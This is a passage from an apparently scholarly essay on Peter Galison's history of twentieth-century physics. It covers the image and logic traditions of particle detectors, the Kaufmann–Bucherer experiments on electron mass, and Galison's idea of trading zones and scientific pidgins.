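These figures depend on the breaks being independent. Suppose instead that a war disrupts all three strands about every 40 years, and that other breaks become rarer, so that each strand still breaks once in 20 years overall. All three would then break in the same year about once in 40 years, or 200 times as often as before. A historian who studied only one strand could not distinguish this case from the independent one.

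The Second World War was a common cause of this kind. The theorist Julian Schwinger worked on radar and learned from it to set aside details that an experiment cannot reach, an approach he then used in the quantum theory of electrons and light. The precise measurements that this theory had to explain relied on wartime microwave technology. Harry Marks, another contributor to the symposium, quotes Galison's judgement that without military electronics and refrigeration the bubble chamber would have remained little more than a curious prototype. *Crises and the history of science* argues that crises in general bring sudden changes of pace. Smaller shocks may do the same. Hughes suggests that the Cambridge–Vienna dispute, besides pushing physicists towards new counters, may have made experimenters more willing to listen to quantum theorists.

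Galison's mechanism also implies that the breaks are not independent. If experimenters keep trusted methods while theory is changing, the breaks should coincide less often than chance would predict. Shared shocks have the opposite effect, making breaks coincide more often. The century has perhaps a dozen datable breaks, too few to separate these effects statistically.

### Whether staggering makes physics stable

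Galison's claim that physics is stable because it is disunified rests largely on analogies with materials. Crystals can fail suddenly along their lines of symmetry, while disordered solids behave more predictably. Layered materials can hold together when one layer cracks. These examples show that disorder can be a source of strength, but not that it was one in physics.

The 1940s are a problem for the causal claim. Theory, experiment and instruments all changed within a decade, yet physics did not break apart and by most measures flourished. Defenders can reply that much survived. Schwinger began his radar work from Maxwell's equations, then about eighty years old, and the new quantum theory kept most of the old one's equations. This is a fair reply, but if defenders count a change as a break only when little survives it, they can no longer use relativity or quantum mechanics as clear examples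 of breaks, since much survived those too.

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann offers a different explanation in *Establishing Commensurability* (1999). He finds it paradoxical to say that disunity makes science coherent, unless disunity leads scientists to do something about it. In his view, scientists aim at a unified science even though they don't have one, and they keep checking whether its parts still fit. He compares them to spiders, which cannot see the whole web but can test from where they stand how tightly it hangs together.

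He also gives an example of physicists who shared an instrument and experiments but still disagreed about theory. In the eighteenth century some physicists believed in one electrical fluid and others in two. Both sides could use the electrophore, a device that produces charge each time someone lifts its lid from a cake of resin. Alessandro Volta, who made the device famous, insisted on one fluid. Georg Christoph Lichtenberg, who built a very large one, argued with him until Volta admitted that everything could be explained both ways.

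The hydrogen case fits Nordmann's explanation at least as well as Galison's. Physicists had for years been comparing values of *J* from spectra with values from specific heats. *"Astonishing successes" and "bitter disappointment"* (Gearhart 2010) describes the two problems as interacting in sometimes surprising ways. Dennison relied on established techniques, but he succeeded because he took a number from one line of work and used it in the other.

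Stability is also different from progress. The philosopher Alan Chalmers, in the symposium on Galison's book, points out that each strand could improve by its own measure without physics as a whole improving. Galison accepts that the measures differ. Accelerator builders, for example, talk about higher energies, while theorists talk about needing fewer fundamental entities. But he answers that dealings between the groups help each group connect its own past and present. Abraham, Lorentz, Poincaré and Einstein disagreed about what mass was, but they all thought that Walter Kaufmann's experiments on fast electrons could count for or against their theories. This gave them a way to compare theories that had no common definition of mass.

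This example also shows a limit of the brick wall image. Bricks support one another simply by touching, but a stable experimental tradition doesn't help theorists who cannot use its results, such as the string theorists of the 1980s. Galison concedes this when he borrows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's image of a cable, whose fibres must be "intimately connected" as well as numerous. An upheaval in one group therefore leaves the field intact only if another group's methods survive it and the people whose own methods failed can use that group's results.

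## Two lines of particle detectors and their merger

In *Image and Logic*, Galison follows detectors because the devices and the people who understood them moved from one problem to the next. Some physicists and their equipment went from tracking low-flying aircraft by radar to computer memories and then to particle detectors. An experiment ends when the group has its result, but a detector builder's problems, such as how to record tracks more sharply or more often, can last for decades.

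This is his main reason for treating instrument building as a third strand of physics rather than a service to experiment. Builders also limit what experimenters can argue, since a group whose detector only counts particles can't offer a photograph as evidence.

Many people both built instruments and ran experiments, including C. T. R. Wilson, who invented the cloud chamber, and Donald Glaser, who invented the bubble chamber. Alan Chalmers asked whether it makes sense to talk of separate strands in such cases. Galison answered that it does only if each cluster of skills has some autonomy. The case for instrument building as a third strand therefore depends on whether detector techniques had a continuous history of their own. Galison thinks they had two such histories, in competing families of detectors that he calls "image" and "logic".

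| Device | Line | What happens when a charged particle passes | What physicists get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud chamber (from 1911) | Image | Droplets form along its path through moist gas | Photographs |
| Nuclear emulsion (from the 1930s) | Image | It alters grains in a thick photographic coating | Tracks under a microscope |
| Bubble chamber (from the early 1950s) | Image | A liquid boils along its path | Photographs |
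| Geiger–Müller counter (from the late 1920s) | Logic | Gas in a tube conducts a pulse of current | Counts |
| Spark chamber (from the late 1950s) | Logic | Sparks jump between plates at high voltage | Positions of sparks |
| Wire chamber (from the 1960s) | Logic | The nearest wires carry a pulse | Electronic signals |

### From particle to record

The cloud chamber began as a way to study weather. At the observatory on Ben Nevis, a Scottish mountain, Wilson had seen coloured rings where the sun shone on clouds, and he wanted to reproduce them in the laboratory. The Royal Society keeps his notebooks in two series, one for meteorology and one for physics, but Galison points out that Wilson worked on both at once in the crucial years. He was looking for the raindrop that forms around a single ion, an atom with an electric charge.

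A charged particle leaves a trail of ions as it crosses the moist gas in a cloud chamber. The experimenter suddenly expands the gas, which cools it and leaves it holding more vapour than it normally could at that temperature. Droplets condense on the ions and form a white line, which a camera photographs.

Patrick Blackett used this method in Cambridge to settle what happens to an alpha particle, which is a fast helium nucleus, when it knocks a proton out of a nitrogen nucleus. Rutherford had found in 1919 that alpha particles sometimes do this, but he had counted flashes on a screen, which couldn't show what became of the alpha particle. A photograph should show three tracks leaving the collision if the alpha particle flew off again, and only two if the nucleus absorbed it.

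Blackett (1948), in *Cloud chamber researches in nuclear physics and cosmic radiation*, describes first checking the method on ordinary collisions. Suppose an alpha particle of mass *M* swerves through an angle *φ*, and the nucleus it strikes, of mass *m*, recoils at an angle *θ* to the alpha particle's original direction. If the collision wastes no energy,

*m*/*M* = sin *φ* / sin(2*θ* + *φ*).

Blackett used the angles in his photographs to calculate a mass of 16.72 for oxygen (the known value was 16.00) and 1.024 for hydrogen (1.008). In 1924 his automatic chamber took 23,000 photographs, which showed more than 400,000 tracks. Eight of the tracks forked in an unusual way, each into only two branches. In each case, the nitrogen nucleus had absorbed the alpha particle, emitted a proton and become a heavy form of oxygen.

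A Geiger–Müller counter gives much less information about each particle. It is a gas-filled tube with a wire along the middle, and a high voltage between the wire and the wall. A passing particle knocks a few electrons loose. These electrons accelerate towards the wire and free many more on the way, which produces a pulse of current. The experimenter can tell from the pulse that something passed and when, but not where it came from or what it did next.

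Physicists got more out of counters by connecting them. Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi looked for coincidences, in which two counters fire together, and Rossi designed a valve circuit to register them. In Galison, in *Abbild und Logik*, a German translation of part of his book, the typical example is an experiment on cosmic rays, particles that reach the earth from space. The experimenters put one counter above a gold bar and another below it. A coincidence suggests that one particle went through both counters and hence through the gold. But two unrelated particles will sometimes hit the counters at nearly the same moment. If the counters fire *R*₁ and *R*₂ times a second, and the circuit accepts pulses that arrive within a time *τ* of each other, the number of accidental coincidences per second is about

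*A* = 2*τR*₁*R*₂.

For example, if each counter fires twice a second and *τ* is a thousandth of a second, there will be about 29 accidental coincidences an hour. An experimenter who records 100 coincidences in an hour can attribute roughly 71 to particles that crossed the gold, but can't tell which ones.

The name "logic" refers to the circuits, which an experimenter can set to record, say, only particles that trigger the first two counters but not the third.

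### One picture or many counts

Image physicists hoped for a "golden event", Galison's term for a single picture so clear that nobody needs further data. Carl Anderson's 1932 photograph of the positron was one, and the 1964 picture of the omega-minus particle, taken at the American laboratory Brookhaven, was another. Logic physicists made equally important discoveries without pictures. In the late 1930s Jabez Street and E. C. Stevenson used counters to show that some particles went much further through lead than electrons of the same energy could, which was early evidence for the muon. Frederick Reines and Clyde Cowan detected the neutrino by placing counters around a tank of liquid near a nuclear reactor.

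Each side worried about a different mistake, and image physicists worried about missing something. They distrusted circuits that rejected most events before anyone had looked at them, whereas film recorded whatever crossed the chamber, predicted or not. They had good reason, since the first electronics of Experiment 1A at Fermilab would have rejected every neutral-current event.

Logic physicists worried more about believing in something that wasn't there. A strange photograph might show a distortion in the liquid or a freak combination of ordinary processes, and nobody could take it again. One of them said of a single picture he had taken himself that anything can happen once. They trusted an effect when they could adjust the apparatus, run it again and see the numbers change.

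Galison explains the difference with the philosopher Hartry Field's distinction between two kinds of reliability. Physicists are less likely to miss a particle with a detector that records everything, and less likely to think a particle passed when none did with one that selects and manipulates events. Galison doesn't think either line was superior overall.

### Teachers, skills and careers

Physicists passed these preferences on along with their skills. Robert Millikan learned the cloud technique by studying Wilson's work and adapted it to measure electric charge on oil drops. He taught it to Anderson, and Anderson taught Glaser. Many of Glaser's students then joined the large bubble-chamber teams of the 1960s.

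People who moved from one image detector to the next could keep using what they knew about photography and about measuring and interpreting tracks. Some cloud-chamber and emulsion groups that couldn't afford a bubble chamber got film from one and analysed that. Logic physicists needed different skills, mainly with high voltages and circuits. According to a 1972 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, a graduate student in a spark-chamber group might help to design equipment and connect computers, while in a bubble-chamber group much of the work would be finding ways to extract information from pictures.

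A technique could survive without much benefiting the person who developed it. Marietta Blau, a physicist in Vienna, experimented with dental X-ray film and pioneered the use of emulsions to record nuclear particles. She later became a refugee and, according to Harry Marks in the symposium on Galison's book, her achievements never brought her material security. Cecil Powell, a former student of Wilson's, made emulsions a major tool of physics at Bristol.

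The best evidence for the two lines comes from someone who wasn't trying to prove Galison's thesis. In a 1977 dissertation, Edward Barboni classified several thousand papers on the weak force by the type of detector and compared each physicist's successive papers. Galison relabels Barboni's "optical" and "electronic" groups as image and logic:

| First paper | Next paper: image | Next paper: logic |
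|---|---|---|
| Image | 2,011 (94%) | 130 (6%) |
| Logic | 85 (6%) | 1,254 (94%) |

In principle, physicists could have produced the same percentages by writing 17 papers in one line and then 17 in the other, so Galison also checks individual careers. For instance, of the 316 publications Reines wrote up to 1995, Galison assigns only one to the image line.

These figures show that physicists rarely changed equipment, but not why. They may have thought their kind of evidence was better, or they may have kept using expensive apparatus because they already had it and knew how to use it. The cases in which physicists did change equipment are more informative. Galison links Cline's wish for clear individual neutral-current events to his earlier experience of searching for single events. Martin Perl likewise drew on earlier bubble-chamber work when he looked for especially convincing events to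 establish the tau, a heavier relative of the electron and muon.

### The factory at Berkeley

In a bubble chamber, the experimenter keeps a liquid hot enough to boil but under too much pressure to do so. When the pressure drops, bubbles form first along the trail of a charged particle. Glaser's early chambers were about an inch long, and in 1953 he recorded cosmic rays in one filled with ether. Stevenson recalls in *The Berkeley Programme* (1993) that Luis Alvarez met Glaser that April and began to develop chambers filled with liquid hydrogen at Berkeley. The Berkeley chamber was eventually six feet long. It held 520 litres of hydrogen and needed about a hundred people to run, according to Times Higher Education's *The cloud men vs the counters* (1998).

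Alvarez modelled his laboratory's organisation on the wartime laboratories where he had worked, Los Alamos and MIT's radar laboratory. Engineers who had liquefied hydrogen for tests of the hydrogen bomb brought their equipment to Berkeley. The liquid hydrogen was dangerous. In 1965 a window failed in a hydrogen chamber at the Cambridge Electron Accelerator at Harvard, and the explosion killed one person and lifted the roof. Laboratories responded with more safety rules and automation, which left physicists with less freedom around the apparatus.

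They also had to deal with the photographs, which grew in number from thousands to millions, as *Fortran, physics, and human nature* (Galison, 1992) describes. Alvarez gave repetitive work to machines but wanted people to go on scanning the film. He thought the important discoveries would be unexpected ones, which he called "zoo-ons", and that people would always be better than machines at spotting them. Lew Kowarski wanted to automate the reading of the film as far as possible. By the mid-1960s, human measurement would have required an absurd amount of labour, and the laboratories moved towards Kowarski's approach.

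Many logic physicists disliked the arrangement because they insisted on control of the experiment. They wanted control over their own work, with the same people building the apparatus, running it and analysing the results. They also wanted to be able to alter the apparatus during the experiment, because they saw this as the way to find out whether a result was genuine. A physicist who received a box of film from someone else's chamber had neither kind of control. Alvarez considered counters crude because they sampled only the small region around them, while his chamber recorded everything in a large volume.

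The complaint about work was partly nostalgia. Galison notes that every generation of physicists thought the next had lost something essential. Alvarez's competitors saw a group of thirty as the end of individualism, but it would seem intimate to a physicist in a later collaboration of 2,500. The complaint about evidence was more serious, though it applied more to how people used bubble chambers than to the chambers themselves. The Gargamelle group, for example, used its bubble chamber for tests with protons, which were the kind of intervention the critics had in mind.

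### Pictures from electronic signals

Both sides had long wanted to combine the detail of a photograph with the selectivity of a circuit. In 1952 Glaser hoped to make a bubble chamber that would photograph only interesting cosmic rays. In the mid-1960s Soviet physicists modified spark chambers to produce visible tracks on demand, but these "streamer chambers" had little influence on particle physics.

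The combination became more practical in the 1960s and 1970s because microelectronics became much more powerful and more laboratories began to collide two beams head-on instead of firing one beam at a fixed target. Head-on collisions scatter particles in every direction, so physicists needed large detectors that surrounded the collision point and could quickly select which events to keep.

The time projection chamber, which David Nygren proposed at Berkeley in the 1970s, records a track as follows. A charged particle crosses a large volume of gas and frees electrons along its path, just as in a counter. An electric field makes these electrons drift towards the end of the chamber at a steady, known speed *v*. Detectors there record where each cluster of electrons arrives, which gives two of the three coordinates of the point it came from. The time *t* that it took to arrive gives the third:

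*z* = *vt*.

If the electrons drift 5 centimetres in a microsecond, a cluster that arrives after 20 microseconds started a metre away. A computer plots thousands of these points and reconstructs the track in three dimensions. The result looks much like a bubble-chamber photograph, but the physicists have it as numbers and can use circuits to select which collisions to record.

Galison considers the merger complete with the discovery of the W and Z particles at CERN in 1983. Carlo Rubbia, who had spent nearly his whole career on the logic side, led one of the experiments, which used a drift chamber that also located tracks by timing electrons. Galison says this was the first time physicists presented a single electronic picture to their colleagues as sufficient proof that a particle existed. Their evidence also included the W's mass, which the two CERN experiments measured as about 81 and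 80 GeV (the unit physicists use for particle masses), close to the theoretical prediction of about 82.

In achieving this success, the logic physicists gave up much of the independence they had defended against Alvarez. Galison compares the electronic teams to a contented python that still shows the outline of what it has swallowed, because they took in members of bubble-chamber groups as those groups closed, and adopted and enlarged the groups' hierarchies.

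### How separate the two lines were

In the symposium, Jeff Hughes argues that Galison exaggerates the early opposition between image and logic so that the later merger looks more dramatic. His best example is a device that Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini built in Cambridge in 1932. Until then, physicists had expanded their cloud chambers at random and hoped a cosmic ray was passing. Only 2 to 5 per cent of the photographs from a small chamber showed one. Blackett and Occhialini put one Geiger counter above the chamber and another below it. When both fired, a relay expanded the chamber before the ions could spread far. About 80 per cent of the photographs now showed a cosmic ray.

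Galison gives this device one short paragraph, and his reply to Hughes doesn't discuss it. The device doesn't fit neatly into a history in which two lines run side by side for fifty years and then meet. Blackett also noticed that the counters were more likely to fire when many particles arrived together, so large showers of particles were far more common in the photographs than in nature. Image physicists would later criticize circuits for this sort of bias, but Blackett considered it one of the method's most important advantages. Still, the counters only controlled when the picture was taken. Physicists read the resulting photograph as they would any other, so the device did less to combine the two kinds of argument than the detectors of the 1980s did.

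Hughes also objects that Galison treats Blackett's nitrogen result as an obvious triumph, although only eight forked tracks in 400,000 supported it. The small number alone isn't a good reason for doubt, because the process is rare. Blackett and D. S. Lees later examined another 350,000 tracks in nitrogen and found four more forks, for a total of twelve in about 750,000. They also examined 750,000 tracks in argon and found none. If the forks had been a fault of the method, and equally likely in both gases, the chance of finding all twelve in nitrogen would have been about 1 in 4,000. Hughes has a stronger point when he says that Rutherford's circle publicised the result heavily and ignored experiments elsewhere that gave less clear or even contradictory evidence.

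Galison responds to the charge that he chose his instruments with hindsight by saying that he wanted to know how certain methods became accepted ways of showing that something is real, not how physicists settled particular disputes. By the 1920s and 1930s physicists and philosophers regularly cited cloud-chamber tracks as the best evidence for atomic particles, so it makes sense to ask how the tracks acquired that authority. This justifies his interest in the cloud chamber, but it doesn't show that image and logic were already rivals before the Second World War.

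The philosopher Kent Staley made a more fundamental criticism in 1999. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) quotes his argument that both lines relied on the same statistical form of reasoning, even when physicists announced a discovery from one golden event. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose that known processes would produce, on average, *b* misleading look-alikes in a whole set of photographs. The chance of finding at least one is

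1 − e^(−*b*).

If *b* is 0.01, the chance is about 1 per cent, and a single photograph is strong evidence. If *b* is 1, the chance is 63 per cent, and the same photograph is very weak evidence. Physicists can't determine *b* from the photograph itself, so they have to estimate it from other data.

Galison had already conceded that image physicists could use statistics. He claimed that they usually didn't need to, whereas a logic physicist had no argument without them. This is true of how people argued, but it understates how much a golden event depends on someone's judgement that the alternatives are rare. Staley's criticism doesn't undermine Galison's account of the separate skills and careers, but it suggests that the two sides had enough in common to understand each other's evidence fairly easily, and that Galison may not need a special contact language to explain how they did so.

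### Instruments for more than one field

Most of Galison's detector builders worked for particle physics. *The transverse science and technology culture* (Shinn and Joerges, 2002) describes builders with a wider range of customers. These "research-technologists" design general-purpose instruments and work between universities, industry and the state. The paper traces the movement to late nineteenth-century Germany.

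Their main example is Jesse Beams, an American physicist who developed the modern ultracentrifuge, a machine that spins samples at very high speed. For his doctorate in 1924 he was supposed to measure how quickly atoms absorb light, but his dissertation centred on the rotating device he built to time it. He spent much of his career making things spin faster. He started with air-driven turbines, then added a flexible shaft, put the rotor in a vacuum to remove air friction, and finally suspended it with magnets. Biologists used the machines to study viruses, engineers to test thin films, and physicists to separate isotopes and measure the pressure of light.

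Beams chaired the physics department at the University of Virginia and also worked for at least eleven other organizations, including companies and the military. Because he had so many users, none of them could dictate what he built. He collected ideas from all of them and designed a basic machine that each could take apart and adapt. According to Shinn and Joerges, builders like him avoid becoming a separate profession, since the groups that use their instruments might then see them as rivals.

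This is a different kind of independence from the one Galison describes. His builders had their own students, skills and meetings within physics, while Beams depended on having customers outside any single field. One career can't show how common Beams's kind of independence was, and his university chair must have made it easier to refuse unwanted work. But both kinds allowed people to improve an instrument for longer than any one experiment required. Instrument builders can therefore work alongside experimenters as more than a service to them if their techniques have support that outlasts particular experiments, and if physicists who distrust one instrument can turn to another prone to different errors.

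## Cooperation without agreement on meaning

A theorist and an experimenter bring different knowledge to the same bubble-chamber photograph. The theorist may think of an electron as part of a quantum field theory or a scheme for unifying the forces of nature. The experimenter knows about the film, the optics and how the liquid hydrogen behaved when the pressure dropped. According to Galison, both leave most of this aside at the scanning table. They can agree that a particle decays at one point in the picture into two lighter ones, one of which escapes unseen, even if they disagree about what a particle is.

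Galison uses the term "trading zone" for a limited setting in which groups agree on how to exchange results, objects or methods without agreeing on what these mean more widely. It can be a laboratory, a conference or an exchange of letters. In his simplest example, two people swap a salt shaker for a statuette. The statuette may be a religious object to one and an ornament to the other, but they only have to agree to the swap.

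Theorists and experimenters have to agree on a procedure for comparing predictions with results, including some way to tell when the two match. They don't need to agree on why anyone should believe the prediction in the first place.

Mass is a hard test of this idea, because Kuhn and Feyerabend both used it as an example of incommensurability. Kuhn argued that physicists can measure Newton's mass and Einstein's mass in the same way only at low speeds. Feyerabend argued that what seems to be one measurement of mass is really several, one for each theory. Yet physicists used Kaufmann's experiments on fast electrons to choose between rival theories of mass.

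### What mass meant to Abraham, Lorentz and Einstein

A moving electron carries electric and magnetic fields with it. Anything that speeds up or turns the electron must also change those fields, so the electron resists acceleration more than it would without a charge. Giovanelli (2026), in *A Stylized Historical Introduction to the Classical Theory of the Electron*, compares this to a body moving through a fluid, which behaves as if it were heavier because it drags some of the fluid along. Physicists called this extra mass "apparent" and wanted to know how much "real" mass an electron also had. Kaufmann (1901), in *The magnetic and electrical deflectability of the Bequerel rays*, remarks that people had often discussed the question but nobody had yet published experiments on it.

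Max Abraham, a German theorist, came to think that electrons had no real mass. He pictured the electron as a rigid sphere with its charge spread evenly, and attributed all its mass to its fields. He hoped to replace Newton's mechanics with the laws of electromagnetism, so that mass would no longer be one of the basic quantities of physics.

Lorentz also came to attribute the electron's mass to its fields, but reluctantly, according to *Electromagnetic Models of the Electron* (Janssen and Mecklenburg, 2004). His main aim was to explain why no experiment could detect the earth's motion through the ether. He proposed that moving bodies, including electrons, contract in their direction of motion. Abraham objected that a flattened electron would need a non-electromagnetic force to hold it together, which would defeat the aim of making physics purely electromagnetic. Henri Poincaré, the French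 mathematician, agreed that it needed such a force and added one to Lorentz's theory.

In 1905 Einstein started from how observers measure space and time with rulers and clocks, without a model of the electron. He concluded that any body becomes harder to accelerate as it approaches the speed of light, whatever it is made of. So Abraham saw the growth of an electron's mass as evidence about what electrons are, while Einstein saw it as a consequence of the nature of space and time.

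### The quantity they could all calculate

A magnetic field pushes a moving electron sideways, bending its path. Physicists defined the electron's transverse mass as the sideways force divided by the sideways acceleration. (They needed a separate "longitudinal" mass for pushes along the direction of motion, because a fast electron resists such pushes more.) Each theorist could calculate transverse mass from his own premises.

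Suppose an electron has mass *m*₀ at rest and moves at a fraction *β* of the speed of light. Lorentz and Einstein both arrived at

*m* = *γm*₀, with *γ* = 1/√(1 − *β*²).

Abraham's formula was

*m* = *m*₀ × (3 / 4*β*²) × [ ((1 + *β*²) / 2*β*) × ln((1 + *β*) / (1 − *β*)) − 1 ].

Both formulas give *m*₀ at low speeds. Giovanelli traces the difference to the electron's shape. Abraham let motion change the fields as Lorentz did, but he kept the electron a sphere, which leaves a logarithm in his formula. If the electron also contracts, the logarithm disappears.

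At 80 per cent of the speed of light, 1 − *β*² is 0.36, and its square root is 0.6. Lorentz and Einstein's formula therefore gives a mass of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times the rest mass. In Abraham's formula, the logarithm is ln 9, about 2.197, and the square bracket is 1.252, which gives a mass of about 1.47 times the rest mass.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Abraham: mass ÷ rest mass | Lorentz and Einstein: mass ÷ rest mass | Gap between them |
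|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1% |
| 50% | 1.12 | 1.15 | 3% |
| 80% | 1.47 | 1.67 | 14% |
| 90% | 1.82 | 2.29 | 26% |

The electrons in cathode-ray tubes of the time reached only about 30 per cent of the speed of light, too slow for the theories' predictions to differ much. Kaufmann instead used radium, which emits electrons at up to about 90 per cent.

He put the radium in a vacuum and sent its electrons through an electric and a magnetic field, which deflected them at right angles to each other, onto a photographic plate. For small deflections of an electron with charge *e*, mass *m* and speed *v*, the electric deflection is proportional to *e*/*mv*² and the magnetic deflection to *e*/*mv*. Dividing the second by the first gives the speed, which the experimenter can then use to work out *e*/*m*. Since radium emits electrons at many speeds, the plate showed a curve, with a different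 speed at each point. If *e*/*m* falls as the speed rises, and the charge stays the same, the mass must be growing.

An experimenter can do all this without knowing whether electrons are spheres or whether there is an ether. But Kaufmann and the theorists still had to work out which quantity they were comparing. In 1901 Kaufmann used a formula that applied only to longitudinal mass. Abraham pointed out that a sideways force does no work on an electron, so the mass Kaufmann was measuring could not be calculated from energy. Abraham calculated it from momentum instead. Kaufmann corrected his analysis and by 1903 had concluded that the electron's mass was entirely electromagnetic, as Abraham believed. Lorentz then showed that his own formula also fitted the data, so Kaufmann repeated the experiment more precisely.

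### Kaufmann's verdict and its reversal

In 1905 and 1906 Kaufmann reported that his new measurements ruled out Lorentz and Einstein's formula. He thought they left only Abraham's theory and one by Alfred Bucherer, a physicist in Bonn, in which the electron flattened but kept the same volume.

All the theorists took this seriously. Lorentz wrote to Poincaré that he would have to give up his hypothesis, adding that he was "at the end of my Latin". The notes to the Einstein Papers, the edition of Einstein's writings and letters, date this letter to 8 March 1906. Poincaré conceded that the whole theory might be in danger. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had carried out the experiment correctly, but he analysed the data in detail and designed a variation that he hoped someone would try. Max Planck recalculated nine of Kaufmann's data points and found that they did not settle the matter.

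Einstein admitted in 1907 that Kaufmann's data seemed to fit Abraham's and Bucherer's theories better than his own. According to the Einstein Papers, he still considered those theories improbable, because their assumptions about a moving electron's mass did not come from a theory covering a wider range of phenomena. So he accepted the test but did not think one experiment outweighed everything else.

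In 1908 Bucherer used a different method. He placed radium between two silvered glass plates a quarter of a millimetre apart, and arranged electric and magnetic fields to push the electrons it emitted in opposite directions. Electrons could get out only if the two forces on them cancelled. With the voltage and magnetic field he used, electrons leaving at right angles to the magnetic field had to travel at about 48 per cent of the speed of light, and those leaving in other directions had to travel faster. Outside the plates the magnetic field alone bent their paths, and the amount of bending gave *e*/*m* at a known speed.

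Bucherer then calculated what *e*/*m* would be for an electron at rest by multiplying each measurement by the mass ratio that a theory predicted for the electron's speed. A correct theory should give the same value every time. For four of the results he printed in 1909, Lorentz's formula gave values between 1.699 and 1.701, while Abraham's gave values that varied much more, including 1.676 and 1.663. Bucherer (1908) wrote to Einstein on 7 September that he had proved the principle of relativity "beyond any doubt".

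Bucherer had not expected this result, and told Einstein a few days later that he had still trusted Kaufmann's measurements when he began. He had even tried to find another reading of Maxwell's equations that would fit them, but in 1909 he dismissed that reading as merely a rule for calculating. He and Einstein also disagreed about force. In a letter in the Einstein Papers, Bucherer says he understands that Einstein would rather avoid the concept, but for the experiment he assumes the usual magnetic force and the mass formula that Lorentz and Einstein shared.

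But Bucherer had not settled the question. Adolf Bestelmeyer, who had done similar experiments, argued in *Bemerkungen zu der Abhandlung Hrn. A. H. Bucherers* (1909) that Bucherer had claimed too much. He worried, among other things, that some electrons might have reached the plate without the two forces on them cancelling. Günther Neumann repeated the experiment with improvements in 1914 and again found that Lorentz's formula fitted. The editors of the Einstein Papers say it took almost a decade to get data that physicists generally accepted. But in 1938 two physicists argued that the early experiments had shown only that mass increases with speed and could not distinguish between the formulas. A deflection experiment precise enough to do so came in 1940, although by 1917 the fine details of hydrogen's spectrum had already independently supported Lorentz and Einstein's formula.

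### What the electron case shows

Feyerabend offered three possible explanations for why physicists believed they were discussing a single experiment. They might care only about formulas, not their meaning, they might switch between theories too quickly to notice, or they might be wrong. Galison thinks none of these fits. Einstein cared a great deal about what theories revealed about the world. Galison knows of no papers, published or unpublished, in which Einstein worked out how charge is distributed in an electron or Lorentz began from Einstein's premises. Einstein and Lorentz also knew that they disagreed, and Lorentz remarked that Einstein "simply postulates what we have deduced."

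This is a convincing reply to Feyerabend, but it is weaker evidence that people can cooperate with very little in common, because these physicists shared a lot. They all used Maxwell's equations, and Janssen and Mecklenburg point out that Lorentz and Abraham started from the same equation of motion for the electron. Bucherer, an experimenter, had his own electron theory, so he hardly needed anyone to explain the theorists' work to him.

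More precise experiments also could not have decided between Lorentz's theory and Einstein's, because both predicted the same numbers. Lorentz went on believing in the ether for the rest of his life. Abraham had hoped to learn what electrons are made of, but as Janssen and Mecklenburg explain, the formula that survived applies to any particle that obeys relativity, so physicists could not use it to learn about the electron's structure. They could use deflection measurements to show that Abraham's number was wrong, but they needed other grounds for deciding what mass was.

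### A dispute over one number

The smallest trading zone that Galison describes consisted of a single number. Since the late nineteenth century, some mathematicians had been trying to count how many curves of a given type fit into a given space. A straight line has degree one, and curves of higher degree can bend in more complicated ways. One space contained 2,875 curves of degree one, and in 1986 mathematicians established that it contained 609,250 of degree two. Two Norwegian mathematicians then used a computer to count the curves of degree three, and by 1990 they had an answer of 2,682,549,425.

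Meanwhile a group of string theorists had arrived at 317,206,375. They had been studying how strings, the tiny objects that replace particles in their theory, scatter off one another. They also offered to supply the numbers for higher degrees, up to ten, within hours. The mathematicians and the physicists could make little sense of each other's methods, but both could see that the numbers disagreed.

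Soon afterwards the Norwegians found an error in their program. When they corrected it, they got 317,206,375 as well.

A faulty method would have had almost no chance of producing the same nine-digit number, so the mathematicians had good reason to take the physicists' methods seriously before they understood them. They did not have to accept the methods as proof, and many didn't. According to Galison, mathematicians joked in those years that a physicist's proof was about as good as a claim to be descended from William the Conqueror with only two gaps.

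Both sides had reasons to continue. The mathematicians wanted the easy route to results that had taken them decades, and the physicists wanted to understand the strange spaces in which their strings were supposed to move. They began to write papers together, then organised conferences and graduate programmes, and within a few years were discussing how to train people to work in both fields.

Exact numbers are unusually easy to exchange. The mathematicians and physicists knew at once that someone had made a mistake, and they found it quickly. Kaufmann's measurements, by contrast, had errors, so physicists spent years arguing about whether the theory or the apparatus was at fault.

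### Jargons, pidgins and creoles

When an exchange continues long enough, the people involved may develop a language for it. Linguists distinguish several stages. A trade jargon is a few shared words. A pidgin has enough grammar for more complicated dealings, but nobody speaks it as a first language. A creole is a pidgin that has become rich enough for children to learn as their first language.

Police Motu, the language that gave Galison the idea, began when the Motu people of what is now Papua New Guinea simplified their own language to trade pots and seafood for game. Europeans, Chinese and others who arrived from the 1870s picked it up. The colonial police, many of whom were not Motu, also learned it and extended it. Many of the people they arrested were important men in their villages, such as headhunters, who took the language home and gave it prestige.

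Galison finds something similar in a textbook. In the 1960s the theorists James Bjorken and Sidney Drell set out to write one book on quantum field theory and ended up writing two. The first, for experimenters and students, gave rules for drawing the diagrams for a collision, turning each diagram into a mathematical expression, and calculating a probability from it. The second was for theorists and contained the proofs. For example, it derived the rule that two electrons cannot occupy the same state, which the first volume only stated. Even the main symbol, *ψ*, had a different meaning in each volume. In the first it described a single particle, and in the second it was an operation that could create or destroy particles at any point in space. Readers of either volume would still agree about how an electron scatters light.

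Pidgins generally have smaller vocabularies and more regular grammar than the languages they come from, and the first volume likewise left out exceptions and difficult cases. Galison insists that these omissions did not make it a lesser version of the theory. Some of its calculations were more elaborate than the proofs in the second volume.

Galison's main example of a scientific creole is biochemistry. Its methods came from biology and chemistry, but students can now train as biochemists from the start. Other attempts at combining fields died out, including iatromechanics, meant to join Newton's mechanics to the study of the body, and "neutronics", which some scientists and engineers hoped would become a field after 1945. He reports a conjecture by linguists that a pidgin is more likely to last if it draws on three or more languages, because no single one can easily reabsorb it. He calls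 it speculative to apply this conjecture to wartime laboratories.

The comparison works well for Bjorken and Drell, who deliberately rewrote a theory for outsiders. It is less useful for the electron experiments, where everyone could use the mathematics they already knew. The curve-counters disagreed productively before they shared any vocabulary beyond the number itself. A contact language therefore doesn't seem necessary for a first exchange, but it becomes more important when people want to keep working together and do more complicated things.

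### Objections to the idea

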